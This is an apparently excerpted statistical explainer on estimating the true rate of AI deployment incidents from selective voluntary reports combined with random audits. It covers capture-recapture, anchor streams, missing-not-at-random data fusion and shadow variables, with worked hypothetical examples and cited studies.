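For AI incidents, leaving reporters out of the random audit sample helps much more if the scheme also collects null returns, which are reports that no incident occurred. With only 120 incident reports, it frees about six audits in 500, and the standard error barely changes. With 2,880 null returns as well, the auditors could use all 500 audits on the 7,000 deployments that sent nothing. If the true total is 600 incidents and 480 of them are among those 7,000 deployments, the standard error falls to about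 76. But every null return has to be true, because a mistaken one enters the certainty stratum as a zero and is never audited under this design.

Volunteered data can also help decide whom to audit. Čiginas and colleagues use them to predict where the outcome varies most and give units there a higher chance of selection. A register could, for instance, audit hospitals more heavily than shops if voluntary reports suggested that hospitals have more incidents. This relies on the pattern among volunteers holding among the others too, but a wrong guess only makes the estimate less precise, because each audited unit is still weighted by one over its known chance of selection.

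The estimate can become much less precise, though. When Čiginas and colleagues set the selection chances in proportion to a single background variable, the typical error in the simulation just described rose from about 0.4% of the total to 4.8%. Some units then have almost no chance of selection and carry an enormous weight if they are selected.

Two applications to Lithuanian data show how much the error depends on what the volunteers contribute. Tax records gave the monthly turnover of 2,232 out of 2,839 service companies, including most of the large ones. In repeated samples of about 242 of the other 607, the typical error was below 0.1% of total turnover. For drug sales at 2,426 pharmacies, the volunteers were the 1,458 branches of the two largest chains, and the typical error was about 0.7%. These branches were much more like the remaining pharmacies than the companies with tax records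 were like the remaining companies. An AI incident database that misses most incidents is in a much worse position than either.

### The anchor stream and cancer recurrences in Georgia

Epidemiologists developed a closely related design in which the random sample, called an *anchor stream*, is drawn from everybody, including people already in the reports. Lyles and colleagues use the example of a retirement community that offers voluntary disease tests on Monday mornings. Residents with symptoms are more likely to turn up, so the positive rate among volunteers doesn't represent the whole community. Staff therefore test a small random sample of all residents after voluntary testing closes.

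*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the design to reports that contain only positive cases, as most AI incident databases do. In its motivating example, a flu season, someone who tests negative in November can still catch flu in January, so only a positive result settles whether that person had flu during the season. Similarly, when incidents are counted by calendar year, an operator that files a null return in June can still have an incident later in the year.

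They used the method to estimate how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients in the Georgia Cancer Registry had a recurrence. The patients were diagnosed between 2013 and 2015 and then had their first surgery at one of five hospitals in the Atlanta area. Hospitals had signalled 83 recurrences. Registry staff checked 73 of these signals against medical records and confirmed 67. In May 2022 the researchers drew a random sample of 200 patients, and staff reviewed their records under the same protocol and found 31 recurrences. The table shows the Georgia counts beside those of the AI example.

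| Group | AI deployments (hypothetical) | Georgia patients |
|---|---|---|
| In the random sample, no incident or recurrence | 470 | 169 |
| In the random sample and in the reports | 6 | 12 |
| In the reports only | 114 | 52 |
| Found only by the random sample | 24 | 19 |
| In neither | 9,386 | 777 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,029 |

The reports contribute 12 + 52 = 64 recurrences. The registry contains 965 patients without a counted report, and 19 of the 188 sampled from this group had a recurrence. The estimated total is 64 + 965 × 19/188, or 161.5, so the reports had captured about 40% of recurrences. The random sample alone gives 159.5 with a standard error of 23.7, and adding the reports reduces the standard error to 19.1. The 95% interval narrows from 113–206 to 124–199 when both are calculated by the same method. Doerfler and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval of 130–204.

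The count is 64 because reviewers disagreed about three of the 67 confirmed reports. The random sample happened to include 15 of the 67 patients, and the second review found no recurrence in three of them. Doerfler and colleagues counted those three as non-cases and assumed that the other 52 reports were accurate. But a fifth of the rechecked reports failed a second review under the same protocol, so perhaps ten of the 52 would have failed it too.

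The random sample can also be used to correct for false reports. In *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) multiply the number of reports by the share that the random sample confirms. In an earlier analysis of the Georgia patients, they estimated 156.2 recurrences, starting from the 83 unchecked signals. In the AI example, if the audit had found no incident at one of the six reported deployments, the 120 reports would count as 100 and the total would be 580. The audit has to include reported deployments to estimate this share, and an estimate based on only six of them is very rough.

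Ge and colleagues also merge several report streams into one list, counting a deployment as reported if any stream contains it. The list could combine the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and a regulator's confidential files, and it would not matter that the first two rely on much of the same news coverage.

### Capture-recapture

The anchor stream is a special case of capture-recapture, a method that biologists devised for counting animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. With reports as the first catch and audited incidents as the second, the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives

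120 × 30 / 6 = 600

Chapman's version adds one to each count to reduce bias in small samples, and gives 121 × 31/7 − 1, or about 535. The gap between 600 and 535 shows how unreliable an estimate is when it depends on an overlap of six.

Epidemiologists often apply the method to two non-random lists of patients. *Hepatitis A surveillance* used Chapman's formula to estimate what share of cases each of two surveillance systems had caught, overall and by age, sex and size of municipality. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* gives four conditions for such a calculation: the population is closed, cases can be reliably linked between the lists, the lists are independent, and every case is equally likely to appear in a given list.

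Two AI incident databases would probably violate the last two requirements. Suppose 200 of 600 incidents are newsworthy and have a 50% chance of entering each database, while the other 400 have a 5% chance. Each database would then hold about 120 incidents, and about 51 would be in both. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be 120 × 120/51, or about 282, less than half the true number. The estimate is too low because newsworthy incidents are more likely to enter both databases, which increases the overlap, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

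More elaborate models do not remove the difficulty. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) explains that every such estimate needs an assumption that the data cannot test, and that models with identical fits to the observed lists can give arbitrarily different totals. As with MAR, the assumption is untestable because the lists contain no information about cases that appear in none of them. The paper recommends producing no estimate when no suitable assumption is available.

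Selecting deployments at random makes the audits independent of the voluntary reports. A deployment with an obscure incident is as likely to be audited as one whose incident made the news, so the share of audited incidents that were reported estimates the share of all incidents that were reported. This holds however unequal the chances of reporting are, as long as the chances of being audited are equal or known. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) calls study design the only "sure-fire" way to satisfy the independence condition in practice.

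Once there is a lottery, however, the classical formulas are a poor way to use it. Lincoln-Petersen in effect estimates the chance that the audit catches an incident from the overlap, as 6/120, when the auditors already know that it is 500/10,000. Its standard error in the example is about 214, compared with 93 for the anchor stream estimate. Lyles and colleagues give an approximation that connects the two:

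1/93² ≈ 1/104² + 1/214²

The combined estimate behaves like an average of the audit-only and Lincoln-Petersen estimates, weighted by their precision. When operators report few incidents, the overlap between the reports and the audit is small, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is very imprecise and the average stays close to the audit-only estimate. If operators had reported 480 incidents, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would have a standard error of about 53 and would receive more weight than the audit-only estimate.

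Simulations by Doerfler and colleagues produced the same ranking. They used a population of 10,000 with 500 cases, a voluntary scheme that caught 38% of the cases, and a random sample of one in ten of the population. The typical error was 52 cases for the anchor stream estimate, 65 for the random sample alone, and 89 for Chapman's formula.

### Reporting probabilities by severity and sector

Auditors can record the severity of the unreported incidents they find, which a registry cannot do. The decomposition then works for each level of severity separately.

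Suppose 60 of the 120 reports describe severe incidents, and three of the 24 unreported incidents in the audit are severe. The severe total is then 60 + 3 × 20 = 120, and the reporting probability for severe incidents is 50%. For mild incidents, the total is 60 + 21 × 20 = 480, and the reporting probability is 12.5%. An analyst with only the database would think half of all incidents are severe, when the true share is about a fifth.

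These figures are less certain than the overall rate because they depend on smaller counts. With only three severe incidents, the probability that a severe incident is reported could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 83%. For mild incidents, the range is about 9% to 19%. The ranges do not overlap in this example, so the audit would show that operators report severe incidents more readily, but not how much more readily.

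Sector is simpler, because the register lists it for every deployment. The analyst estimates the total for hospitals and for shops separately and adds the estimates. Doerfler and colleagues note that this also works if the auditors hold a separate lottery in each sector, which would guarantee enough hospitals in the sample.

Averages can be corrected in the same way. If the 20% of incidents that are reported cost an average of $50,000 and the unreported ones in the audit average $5,000, the average over all incidents is 0.2 × $50,000 + 0.8 × $5,000 = $14,000. Lyles and colleagues tested this with a simulated blood marker whose true average among infected people was 7.5. The average from voluntary tests alone was 9.1, because people with symptoms had higher levels and got tested more often. Adding the random sample brought the average estimate to about 7.6.

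### What the audit has to get right

This design relies on the audit meeting certain conditions, rather than on any assumption about reporting. Lyles and colleagues state most of these conditions for disease testing, and the conditions apply to AI deployments as follows.

- The frame is complete. It lists every deployment in use during the period, and the number of deployments is known.
- The lottery takes place after the reporting window closes. An operator who learned in time that auditors were coming might file a report for that reason, and reporting would then depend on selection. Operators may know in advance that some audits will happen. That might lead more of them to report, but it would not bias the estimate.
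- Every selected operator cooperates, or so nearly every one that the exceptions cannot matter.
- The auditors classify each deployment correctly, under the same definition of an incident that the database uses.
- The auditors can tell exactly which of the deployments they examined are in the reports. Kim and Tam match units by a unique identifier where one exists, and otherwise estimate the match from details such as names and postcodes. A report that names only a chatbot, and not the organisation using it, would be hard to match to any one deployment.

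An estimate from the audit alone depends on the sampling frame, cooperation and correct classification, but it doesn't require matching reports to audited incidents. If auditors failed to match two of the six reported incidents in their sample to their reports, they would count 26 incidents as unreported. The combined estimate would rise from 600 to about 638, while the audit-only estimate would stay at 600. That error of about 38 incidents is more than three times the 11 incidents by which the reports reduced the standard error. Where operators report few incidents and matching is doubtful, an analyst may do better to estimate the rate from the audit alone and use the reports only to study which incidents go unreported.

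## Audits without incident outcomes: reporting that depends on a recorded feature

Finding out whether a deployment had an incident last year is slow. Auditors may have to search logs, trace complaints and question staff, and the operator's lawyers may object. Checking how a system is set up is much easier. For example, an auditor might only need to see whether it can act without a person approving each step. Systems with that feature may have more incidents, so it is a possible correlate (M). Wang and colleagues worked out when an audit that records only M, combined with selective reports that record incidents, is enough to identify the incident rate.

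### Two incomplete datasets

The reporting data (G = 1) cover every deployment on the register, and the analyst knows X, such as the sector, for each one. An operator that files a report (R = 1) states whether it had an incident (Y) and whether its system acts without approval (M). If the operator files nothing (R = 0), both Y and M are missing. If filing depends on M, the data are missing not at random (MNAR).

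The audit (G = 2) records X and M but never Y. Here R = 1 means the auditors managed to record M. Neither the audit nor the returns alone can give an incident rate, because the audit has no data on incidents and the returns don't show how many of the deployments that sent no return act without approval.

Wang and colleagues combine the two datasets under three assumptions:

1. Missing at random in the audit: given X, whether the auditors recorded M does not depend on M.
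2. Selection at random: given X, M has the same distribution in the audit as in the population that the reports cover.
3. The exclusion: given X and M, whether an operator files does not depend on Y.

The researchers make the first two assumptions in both of their models, but the exclusion only in Model 1. If auditors draw deployments by lottery from the register and record M for every one they draw, the first two assumptions hold by design. The New York hospital data did not come from such a lottery, so the researchers had to assume that patients in the same county were alike in M three years apart.

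The exclusion allows filing and incidents to be strongly related overall. Operators of systems that act without approval might have many incidents and rarely file, and then the deployments that didn't file would have a higher incident rate than those that did. The exclusion rules out any further link between filing and incidents among deployments with the same X and M. If two hospitals both run systems that act without approval, they must be equally likely to file even if only one had an incident.

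The method also needs some returns from every combination of X and M that occurs. In the published version of their work, Wang and colleagues state this condition as every variable having full support. If no shop with a system that acts without approval filed a return, the returns would provide no data for estimating the incident rate of such shops.

### Deriving the rate

The aim is the incident rate on the register, E[Y | G = 1]. The derivation begins by splitting it into groups of deployments with the same x and m:

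E[Y | G = 1] = Σ E[Y | x, m, G = 1] × p(m | x, G = 1) × p(x | G = 1)

This weighted average of the group rates follows from the law of total expectation and requires no assumptions. The analyst cannot calculate it yet because the first two factors involve silent deployments.

By the exclusion, silent deployments have incidents as often as filers with the same x and m, so the group rates can come from the returns:

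= Σ E[Y | x, m, R = 1, G = 1] × p(m | x, G = 1) × p(x | G = 1)

By selection at random, M has the same distribution in the audit, given x:

= Σ E[Y | x, m, R = 1, G = 1] × p(m | x, G = 2) × p(x | G = 1)

Finally, because M is missing at random in the audit, the units for which auditors recorded M represent the rest:

= Σ E[Y | x, m, R = 1, G = 1] × p(m | x, R = 1, G = 2) × p(x | G = 1)

The analyst can now estimate every factor. The incident rates come from the returns, the distribution of M comes from the audit, and the distribution of X comes from the register.

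### An example with 4,800 returns

This example uses a new register of 10,000 deployments and omits X to keep the arithmetic short. Operators file 4,800 returns, including null returns. A random audit finds that 30% of deployments act without human approval.

| | Acts without approval | Needs approval | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of audit sample | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Implied number of deployments | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
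| Returns | 600 | 4,200 | 4,800 |
| Share that filed | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| Incidents in the returns | 120 | 84 | 204 |
| Incident rate among filers | 20% | 2% | 4.25% |

The naive estimate is the rate among filers, 204/4,800 or 4.25%. It is too low under the exclusion because systems that act without approval make up 30% of the register but only 12.5% of the returns. The fused estimate gives each group its proper share:

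0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%

That is 740 incidents, of which operators reported 204, so the reporting probability is about 28%.

If the register already listed which systems need approval, M would be part of X, and we could reweight as we did for hospitals and shops, without an audit. Because the register doesn't list this, we use the audit to estimate the share of systems that act without approval. The formula uses only this share from the audit, so we don't need to know which silent deployments act without approval.

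Without the audit, the share of the 5,200 silent deployments that act without approval could be anything from 0% to 100%. Even if the exclusion holds, the returns alone are therefore compatible with any incident rate from 3.1% to 12.4%. *Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of the Causal Effect Under Outcome-Independent MNAR Confounding* (2024) addresses a similar problem in causal studies, where a background variable is missing for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The incomplete data give only bounds on the effect, and the paper describes data fusion as a straightforward solution for analysts who can find a suitable second dataset.

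### Weighting the returns

Wang and colleagues calculate their estimate by weighting each return by one over the probability that an operator of that kind files. They can't estimate that probability in the usual way, by comparing filers with non-filers, because M is missing for all the non-filers. Instead, they choose the filing probabilities so that the weighted returns match the audit's figures for M. In the example, 600 returns represent 3,000 deployments that act without approval, so each gets a weight of 5. The other 4,200 returns represent 7,000 deployments, so each gets a weight of 5/3. The weighted number of incidents is 120 × 5 + 84 × 5/3 = 740, as before.

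With two groups, simple division gives the weights. If M is a quantity such as the number of complaints, the analyst also needs a model of how the filing probability changes as complaints increase. Wang and colleagues use a logistic curve, and their proof that the estimate approaches the truth as the data grow holds only if that curve is correct.

The method was tested on artificial data with 2,000 units, split about evenly between the two datasets. Y was the sum of X, M and random noise, and its true average in the first dataset was 1.8. Units with a high M were more likely to have their values observed, so the observed values of Y were too high on average. The table gives the results for one simulated dataset.

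| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data fusion | 1.767 | 1.598 to 1.930 |
| Regression on X, assuming missing at random (MAR) | 2.007 | 1.869 to 2.139 |
| Multiple imputation | 1.505 | 1.285 to 1.725 |

Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with predictions from the other variables. Only the data fusion interval contains 1.8.

Over 1,000 simulated datasets of this size, the average error was −0.002 for data fusion and 0.270 for the MAR regression. The regression's error was almost the same with 500 units, so collecting more data of the same kind would not have reduced it. Data fusion had a somewhat higher variance, 0.009 compared with 0.006 for the regression.

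The method's average error also stayed small when the fitted filing curve had the wrong shape, using M where the true filing probability depended on the square of M. Data fusion had an average error of −0.017 in this case, against −0.544 for the MAR regression. But in all the Model 1 simulations, filing depended on X and M alone, so they did not test how the method performs when the exclusion is false.

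### A related formula for a single dataset

Mathur, Seaman and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating conditional means under missingness-not-at-random with incomplete auxiliary variables*, arrived at a similar formula while studying a more common problem. Analysts often add auxiliary variables, which are not of interest themselves, in the hope of making the data MAR, but these variables frequently have missing values too. Mathur and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, adding incomplete variables doesn't turn MNAR data into MAR data.

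They propose a formula called Marginalization over Incomplete Auxiliaries (MIA). In the notation used here, with M as the auxiliary variables, it is

E[Y | X] = Σ E[Y | X, m, complete] × p(m | X, recorded)

where "complete" means that the dataset holds X, M and Y for a unit, and "recorded" means that it holds at least X and M. Averaging the result over X gives the incident rate.

M can contain several variables. Let M* be the ones whose values, given X, are independent of which values of X and M the dataset holds. The formula is correct if both of these conditions hold:

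- E[Y | X, M, complete] = E[Y | X, M]
- E[Y | X, M] = E[Y | X, M*]

The condition on complete units serves as the exclusion. It requires units with complete data to have incidents as often as other units with the same X and M. The condition on M* requires that, once X and M* are known, the auxiliary variables that are more likely to be recorded at some values than at others do not help to predict the average of Y. If M is a single variable that auditors record at random, M* is M and this condition holds automatically. The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the formula can occasionally be right when one fails.

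Mathur and colleagues recommend random audits for this purpose. In their example, a study measures quality of care only in randomly audited periods, which satisfies the condition on M*. They warn that audits prompted by suspected poor care would probably violate it.

Applying the MIA formula to an AI incident register requires care because operators that file also state M. Suppose auditors examine 500 of the 10,000 deployments in the example. The analyst then knows M for the 4,800 filers and about 260 silent deployments. Only 14% of this combined group act without approval, so the formula gives an incident rate of 4.6%, barely above the naive estimate. The condition on M* fails because the combined group is mostly filers.

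The analyst could avoid this by using M only where the auditors recorded it. The complete units would be the roughly 240 deployments that were audited and also filed a return, of which about 30 act without approval. The formula would be correct under the exclusion, but its standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues' method has a standard error of about 0.6 points with the same audit, because it takes the incident rates from all 4,800 returns and uses the audit only for each group's share. The MIA formula is more useful when the return form has no question about M.

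Mathur and colleagues prove that when X is complete and Y is not, as in a register, MIA is correct in strictly more MNAR situations than the usual formula, which assumes MAR. The MAR formula is then wrong except by coincidence. The proof requires that every pattern of gaps can occur, and that no link between a variable and the gaps disappears only in certain subgroups.

MIA is correct in more situations than the MAR estimator, but it isn't always more accurate. In the simulated designs that met MIA's conditions, its average error was at most 0.01 with 2,000 or more units. In one design that violated them, with 1,000 units and a true value of 0.54, the average error was 1.06 for MIA and 0.68 for the MAR estimator. That design let M influence whether X was missing. This can't happen in a register that lists X for every deployment, but the exclusion can still fail there.

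### If an incident makes filing less likely

In the example with 4,800 returns, if operators that had an incident were, in both groups, half as likely to file as operators that didn't, the same table could arise as follows.

- Of the 3,000 deployments that act without approval, 1,000 had an incident. Their operators filed with probability 12%, and the others with probability 24%. That makes 120 incident reports and 480 null returns.
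- Of the 7,000 deployments that need approval, about 275 had an incident. Their operators filed with probability 30.6%, and the others with probability 61.2%. That makes 84 incident reports and 4,116 null returns.

The table is the same as before, but there were about 1,275 incidents, the true rate is 12.7%, and the reporting probability is 16% instead of 28%. The error could also go the other way. If operators with an incident were one and a half times as likely to file, perhaps because journalists had already found out, the same returns and audit would fit a true rate of 5.2%.

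These accounts resemble the pairs of equally well-fitting models that Molenberghs and colleagues constructed. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) explains that, for such pairs, any statistic calculated from the observed data has the same distribution under both models, whatever the sample size. Examining M at all 10,000 deployments would therefore not help an analyst choose between 7.4% and 12.7%.

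The calculated uncertainty does not reflect this. With an audit of 500, the 95% interval around 7.4% runs from about 6.2% to 8.6%, which does not contain 12.7%. If the auditors had recorded incidents at those 500 deployments and combined them with the returns, the standard error would have been about 1.0 percentage point instead of 0.6. The audit without incident outcomes therefore gives a narrower interval, but that interval is valid only if the exclusion holds.

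Whether the exclusion is believable depends partly on timing. *Estimating Average Causal Effects with Incomplete Exposure and Confounders* (2025) considers a similar assumption reasonable in studies that measure background variables before the outcome occurs, because the outcome cannot yet have influenced what is missing. It is less plausible if the reasons for the gaps, such as poor health, also affect the outcome. The assumption is harder to defend for incident returns, because an operator can complete a return only after the period it covers. A scheme could ask operators in January to commit to filing, but an operator that had incidents during the year could still drop out in December.

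Choosing M well can make the exclusion more plausible. Mathur and colleagues advise including in M anything that influences both the outcome and whether it is recorded. For instance, an understaffed operator may maintain its system poorly and also fail to file returns. The auditors and the return form should then both record staffing as well as human approval.

They also advise including the steps between the outcome and its absence from the data. If incidents discourage filing only because they lead to complaints, and complaints alarm the lawyers, then recording the number of complaints would restore the exclusion. But a manager who knows about an incident may keep quiet before anyone has complained, and neither the complaint log nor the system's settings would show it. When the outcome affects its own reporting and no measured variable accounts for the link, Mathur and colleagues call the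 situation "in a sense, hopeless", because the data cannot identify the average without further restrictions.

Under Model 1, the analyst therefore doesn't need a full account of why operators fail to file. Fear of lawsuits, lack of staff and forgetfulness can all contribute, in any proportions, as long as together they make filing depend only on X and M. This condition is still an assumption about why reports are missing, and neither the returns nor an audit of M can test it.

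## Audits without incident outcomes: reporting that depends on the incident

Model 1 allows incidents and filing to be linked only through X and M. Wang and colleagues proposed Model 2 for cases where the incident itself affects filing. In this model, filing can depend on Y to any degree, but it must not also depend on M. The auditors do the same work as in Model 1.

### Shadow variables

Model 2 builds on the work on *shadow variables* in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng, 2015). A shadow variable is related to the outcome but, given the outcome and the observed features, does not affect whether the outcome is recorded.

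One of their examples is a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Researchers asked teachers to assess the children, but some teachers did not respond. Their decision may have depended on how troubled the child seemed. The researchers also had a parent's report for every child. Parents and teachers probably agree fairly often, so the two reports are related. But if two children seem equally troubled to their teachers, the parents' opinions are unlikely to affect which teacher responds. The parent's report can therefore serve as a shadow variable for the teacher's.

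In that study, the shadow variable was available for every child. In Model 2, an operator that files nothing leaves both Y and M missing, which is why an audit is needed. The model keeps the two assumptions about the audit from Model 1 and adds three conditions:

1. Exclusion: given X and Y, whether an operator files does not depend on M.
2. Relevance: among filers with the same X, M is related to Y.
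3. Completeness: M varies with Y in enough ways that only one pattern of filing can explain the data.

Because Y is a yes/no variable here, relevance at every value of X guarantees completeness. If Y had more than two values, completeness would be a separate requirement.

### A flag on system logs

*Efficient Nonparametric Inference for Mediation Analysis with Nonignorable Missing Confounders* (2024) suggests that an imperfect measurement of the missing variable might serve as a shadow variable. For AI incidents, this measurement could be a flag from software that scans a system's logs for signs of harm. The software misses some incidents and raises some false alarms.

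Suppose a new register lists 10,000 deployments, and operators file 5,600 returns stating whether they had an incident and whether the software flagged their system. Auditors check a random sample and find flags on 17% of systems. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example omits X and treats the 17% as exact.

| | Reported an incident | Filed a null return | Filed nothing | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
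| Flagged | 160 | 540 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 4,860 | 3,400 | 8,300 |
| Total | 200 | 5,400 | 4,400 | 10,000 |

The first two columns come from the returns and the last from the audit. Subtraction gives the third. Of the 5,600 filers, 200 (3.6%) had an incident.

Let each incident report stand for w₁ deployments with incidents, and each null return for w₀ deployments without. These weights are one over the probability of filing. Under the exclusion, flagged and unflagged incidents have the same weight, because operators are equally likely to report them. The same goes for null returns. The weighted returns must add up to the audit's totals:

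160w₁ + 540w₀ = 1,700

40w₁ + 4,860w₀ = 8,300

The only solution is w₁ = 5 and w₀ = 1.667. Operators therefore report one incident in five, and 60% of operators without an incident file a null return. The 200 reports represent 200 × 5 = 1,000 incidents, so the incident rate is 10%, nearly three times the rate among filers.

The flag can also be treated as a medical test with known error rates. Among filers, the software flagged 160 of 200 deployments with incidents (80%) and 540 of 5,400 without (10%). The exclusion implies that these percentages also hold for silent deployments. If the incident rate is r, the share of deployments on the register that are flagged must be 0.8r + 0.1(1 − r). Setting this equal to the audit's 17% gives r = 10%.

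This second calculation also shows why relevance matters. If the software flagged half of all systems at random, both equations would become 100w₁ + 2,700w₀ = 5,000. Any incident rate from 2% to 46% would then fit, the same range as without a flag.

### The odds ratio

Wang and colleagues describe the selectiveness of reporting with an *odds ratio*. The odds of silence are the probability of filing nothing divided by the probability of filing. The odds ratio compares these odds for deployments with and without an incident:

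OR = [P(R = 0 | Y = 1) / P(R = 1 | Y = 1)] ÷ [P(R = 0 | Y = 0) / P(R = 1 | Y = 0)]

In the flag example, the odds ratio is (0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.4/0.6) = 6. It would be 1 if incidents had no effect on filing. The exclusion means that it is the same for flagged and unflagged systems.

The returns cannot show how common flags are among silent deployments, so the analyst works it out from the audit:

p(m, R = 0 | G = 1) = p(m | R = 1, G = 2) − p(m, R = 1 | G = 1)

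The share of deployments that were both flagged and silent is 0.17 − 0.07 = 0.10, or 1,000 of the 10,000. Flags are therefore 1.8 times as common among silent deployments (22.7%) as among filers (12.5%). Under the exclusion, this gap can only mean that incidents were more common among silent deployments, and only an odds ratio of 6 produces a gap of this size.

Multiplying the odds of an incident among filers by the odds ratio, 6, then gives the odds among silent deployments. Flagged filers reported 160 incidents and 540 null returns, so the odds for flagged silent deployments are 960 to 540, and 64% of those 1,000 deployments had an incident. For unflagged systems, the odds become 240 to 4,860, which implies incidents at 4.7% of the 3,400 silent deployments. The unreported incidents total 640 flagged + 160 unflagged = 800, and adding the 200 reported ones gives 1,000 again.

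If the model includes X, the analyst repeats these steps for each sector or other group. If M and Y are continuous, such as the number of complaints and the cost of the damage, the pair of equations becomes an integral equation. Wang and colleagues solve it by choosing a formula for the odds ratio and another for the probability that a unit with Y = 0 files a report. Their estimate approaches the truth as the data grow only if both formulas are correct.

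### Outcomes with more than two values

A yes/no flag is not enough if the outcome has three values (no incident, mild or severe) and reporting differs between them. Suppose the returns include 100 reports of mild incidents and 100 of severe ones, and the software flagged 70 of the mild ones and 90 of the severe ones. There are then three unknown weights but only two equations. One solution has 100 mild incidents and 800 severe ones on the register. Another has about 1,033 mild and 100 severe. Both match the returns and the audit exactly, although the first has eight times as many severe incidents.

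Li and Mu (2026), in *Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimation With Missing Not at Random Data*, cite the general rule that, for variables with a finite number of values, completeness requires the shadow variable to have at least as many values as the outcome. Software that distinguished "warning" from "critical" would provide the third equation. But the equations also have to be independent. If mild and severe incidents triggered each alert level equally often, the equations would identify the total number of incidents but not how many were severe.

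*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) expresses completeness as a property of the table of returns. Each row is a value of the shadow variable, and each column is a value of the outcome. The weights are unique if no column is a combination of the others (full column rank). Without this condition, the shadow variable may still narrow the range of possible answers.

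### Weak flags and wide intervals

Even when Model 2 identifies the incident rate, the estimate may be imprecise. In the flag example, the formula divides sampling error in the audit's flag rate by 0.7, the difference between the software's 80% and 10% flag rates. With an audit of 500 deployments, the standard error of the incident rate is about 2.4 percentage points. If the auditors had instead recorded incidents at 500 deployments and combined them with the returns, the standard error would have been about 1.1 points. They would have to check the flags of more than 2,500 deployments to match that. Flag checks are therefore worth doing for precision only if they cost much less than full audits.

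If the software flagged only 15% of systems with incidents and 10% of those without, relevance would technically hold, but with 500 checks the standard error would be about 27 percentage points. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) argues that the degree of relevance matters in practice, though researchers usually treat relevance as either present or absent.

His simulations show that standard confidence intervals can be misleading when relevance is weak. He estimated how strongly the outcome affects reporting, making relevance shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Standard 95% intervals contained the true value in 92% of simulations with 500 units, 89% with 2,000 and 91% with 8,000, so larger samples did not fix the problem. Intervals from an alternative method contained it close to 95% of the time throughout, but usually by having no upper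 or lower limit. At a fixed relevance of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, this happened in 93% of simulations with 8,000 units.

### Operators who read their own flags

In the flag example, the exclusion means that an operator with an incident is equally likely to report it whether or not the software flagged it. This is doubtful if the operator can see the flag. The operator may learn about the incident from the flag. The flag also creates a record that a regulator might later find, which makes not reporting riskier.

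Suppose there are still 1,000 incidents, 800 of them flagged, but operators report 24% of the flagged incidents and 4% of the others. The scheme receives 192 reports of flagged incidents and eight of unflagged ones, again 200 in total. The analyst sees flags on 96% of reported incidents and wrongly concludes that the software catches 96% of all incidents. At that detection rate, fewer incidents would produce the audit's 17% flag rate, so the estimated incident rate falls to about 8.1%, below the true 10%.

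The bias can also be in the opposite direction, for example if lawyers discourage reports when a flag already documents what the operator knew. If operators reported 17.5% of flagged incidents and 30% of unflagged ones, there would again be 200 reports, but the estimate would be 11.7%.

If operators learn about incidents only from their flags and decide whether to file based on the flag alone, then filing depends on M and, once M is known, not on Y. This is the exclusion assumption of Model 1. Model 2 is appropriate if operators learn about incidents from other sources and ignore the flags. Many operators would presumably use both, and neither model fits them.

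Bücker proved a related result for lenders, who observe repayment only for the applicants they accept. If a lender decides by a score designed to predict default as well as possible, any characteristic that improves the score also affects acceptance, so it cannot be a shadow variable for default. He examined 9,780 credit applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000 of them. Tests did not reject the exclusion for four of the 13 recorded characteristics, and those four barely predicted default. An earlier analysis of the same data, which Bücker co-authored, had used the number of months at the current address because it seemed to have no effect on acceptance, but it also had almost no relation to default.

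An operator's compliance team might likewise use every available warning sign to judge whether an incident occurred, and then decide whether to file based on that judgement. The most promising flag is therefore one the operator never sees. Auditors could run their own detector on stored logs after the reporting deadline. They would have to run it on filers' logs too, because the method needs the detector's error rates among filers. It would be enough to run it for all 200 operators that reported an incident and a sample of those that filed null returns.

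Chen and colleagues studied a similar arrangement in customer service, where many customers do not leave a rating. They used large language models to score transcripts, so no customer could have reacted to the scores. In experiments with real customer-service dialogues, once the rating was known, the scores added little or nothing to predictions of who would leave one. They advise writing prompts that focus on the outcome, such as whether the customer's problem was solved. Details about the customer's personality might make the score more accurate, but they could also predict who responds, so Chen and colleagues recommend putting these details in X.

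Even when operators cannot see the flag, the estimate can be biased if both the detector and the operators respond to an incident's severity. Suppose half of the 1,000 incidents are severe, and the auditors' detector flags all of the severe ones but only 60% of the mild ones. If operators report 30% of severe incidents and 10% of mild ones, the detector flags 90% of reported incidents, compared with 80% of all incidents. The estimated rate is then about 8.8% instead of 10%. The exclusion fails because Y records only whether an incident happened, not how severe it was. Recording severity as part of the outcome would fix this, but the detector would then need at least three levels.

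### Artificial data and New York hospital records

Wang and colleagues tested Model 2 on artificial data in which its assumptions held and 40–50% of the values were missing. The true average was −0.659. Over 1,000 datasets of 2,000 units each, the average error was 0.015 for data fusion, 0.079 for multiple imputation and 0.358 for a regression that assumed MAR. When they left a term out of the filing formula, data fusion's average error rose to 0.084. With the same term left out and only 500 units, it was 0.087, so more data hardly helped.

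They then applied both models to the New York hospital data. The March 2020 dataset covered 78,119 patients, with 70% of admission records missing, and the March 2023 dataset covered 38,237, with 46% missing. X was the patient's county and M was race. Race affects which records are incomplete in Model 1, while hospitalisation affects which are incomplete in Model 2, with race as the shadow variable.

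| Method | Hospitalisation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.740 | 0.719 to 0.757 |
| Model 2 | 0.784 | 0.756 to 0.807 |
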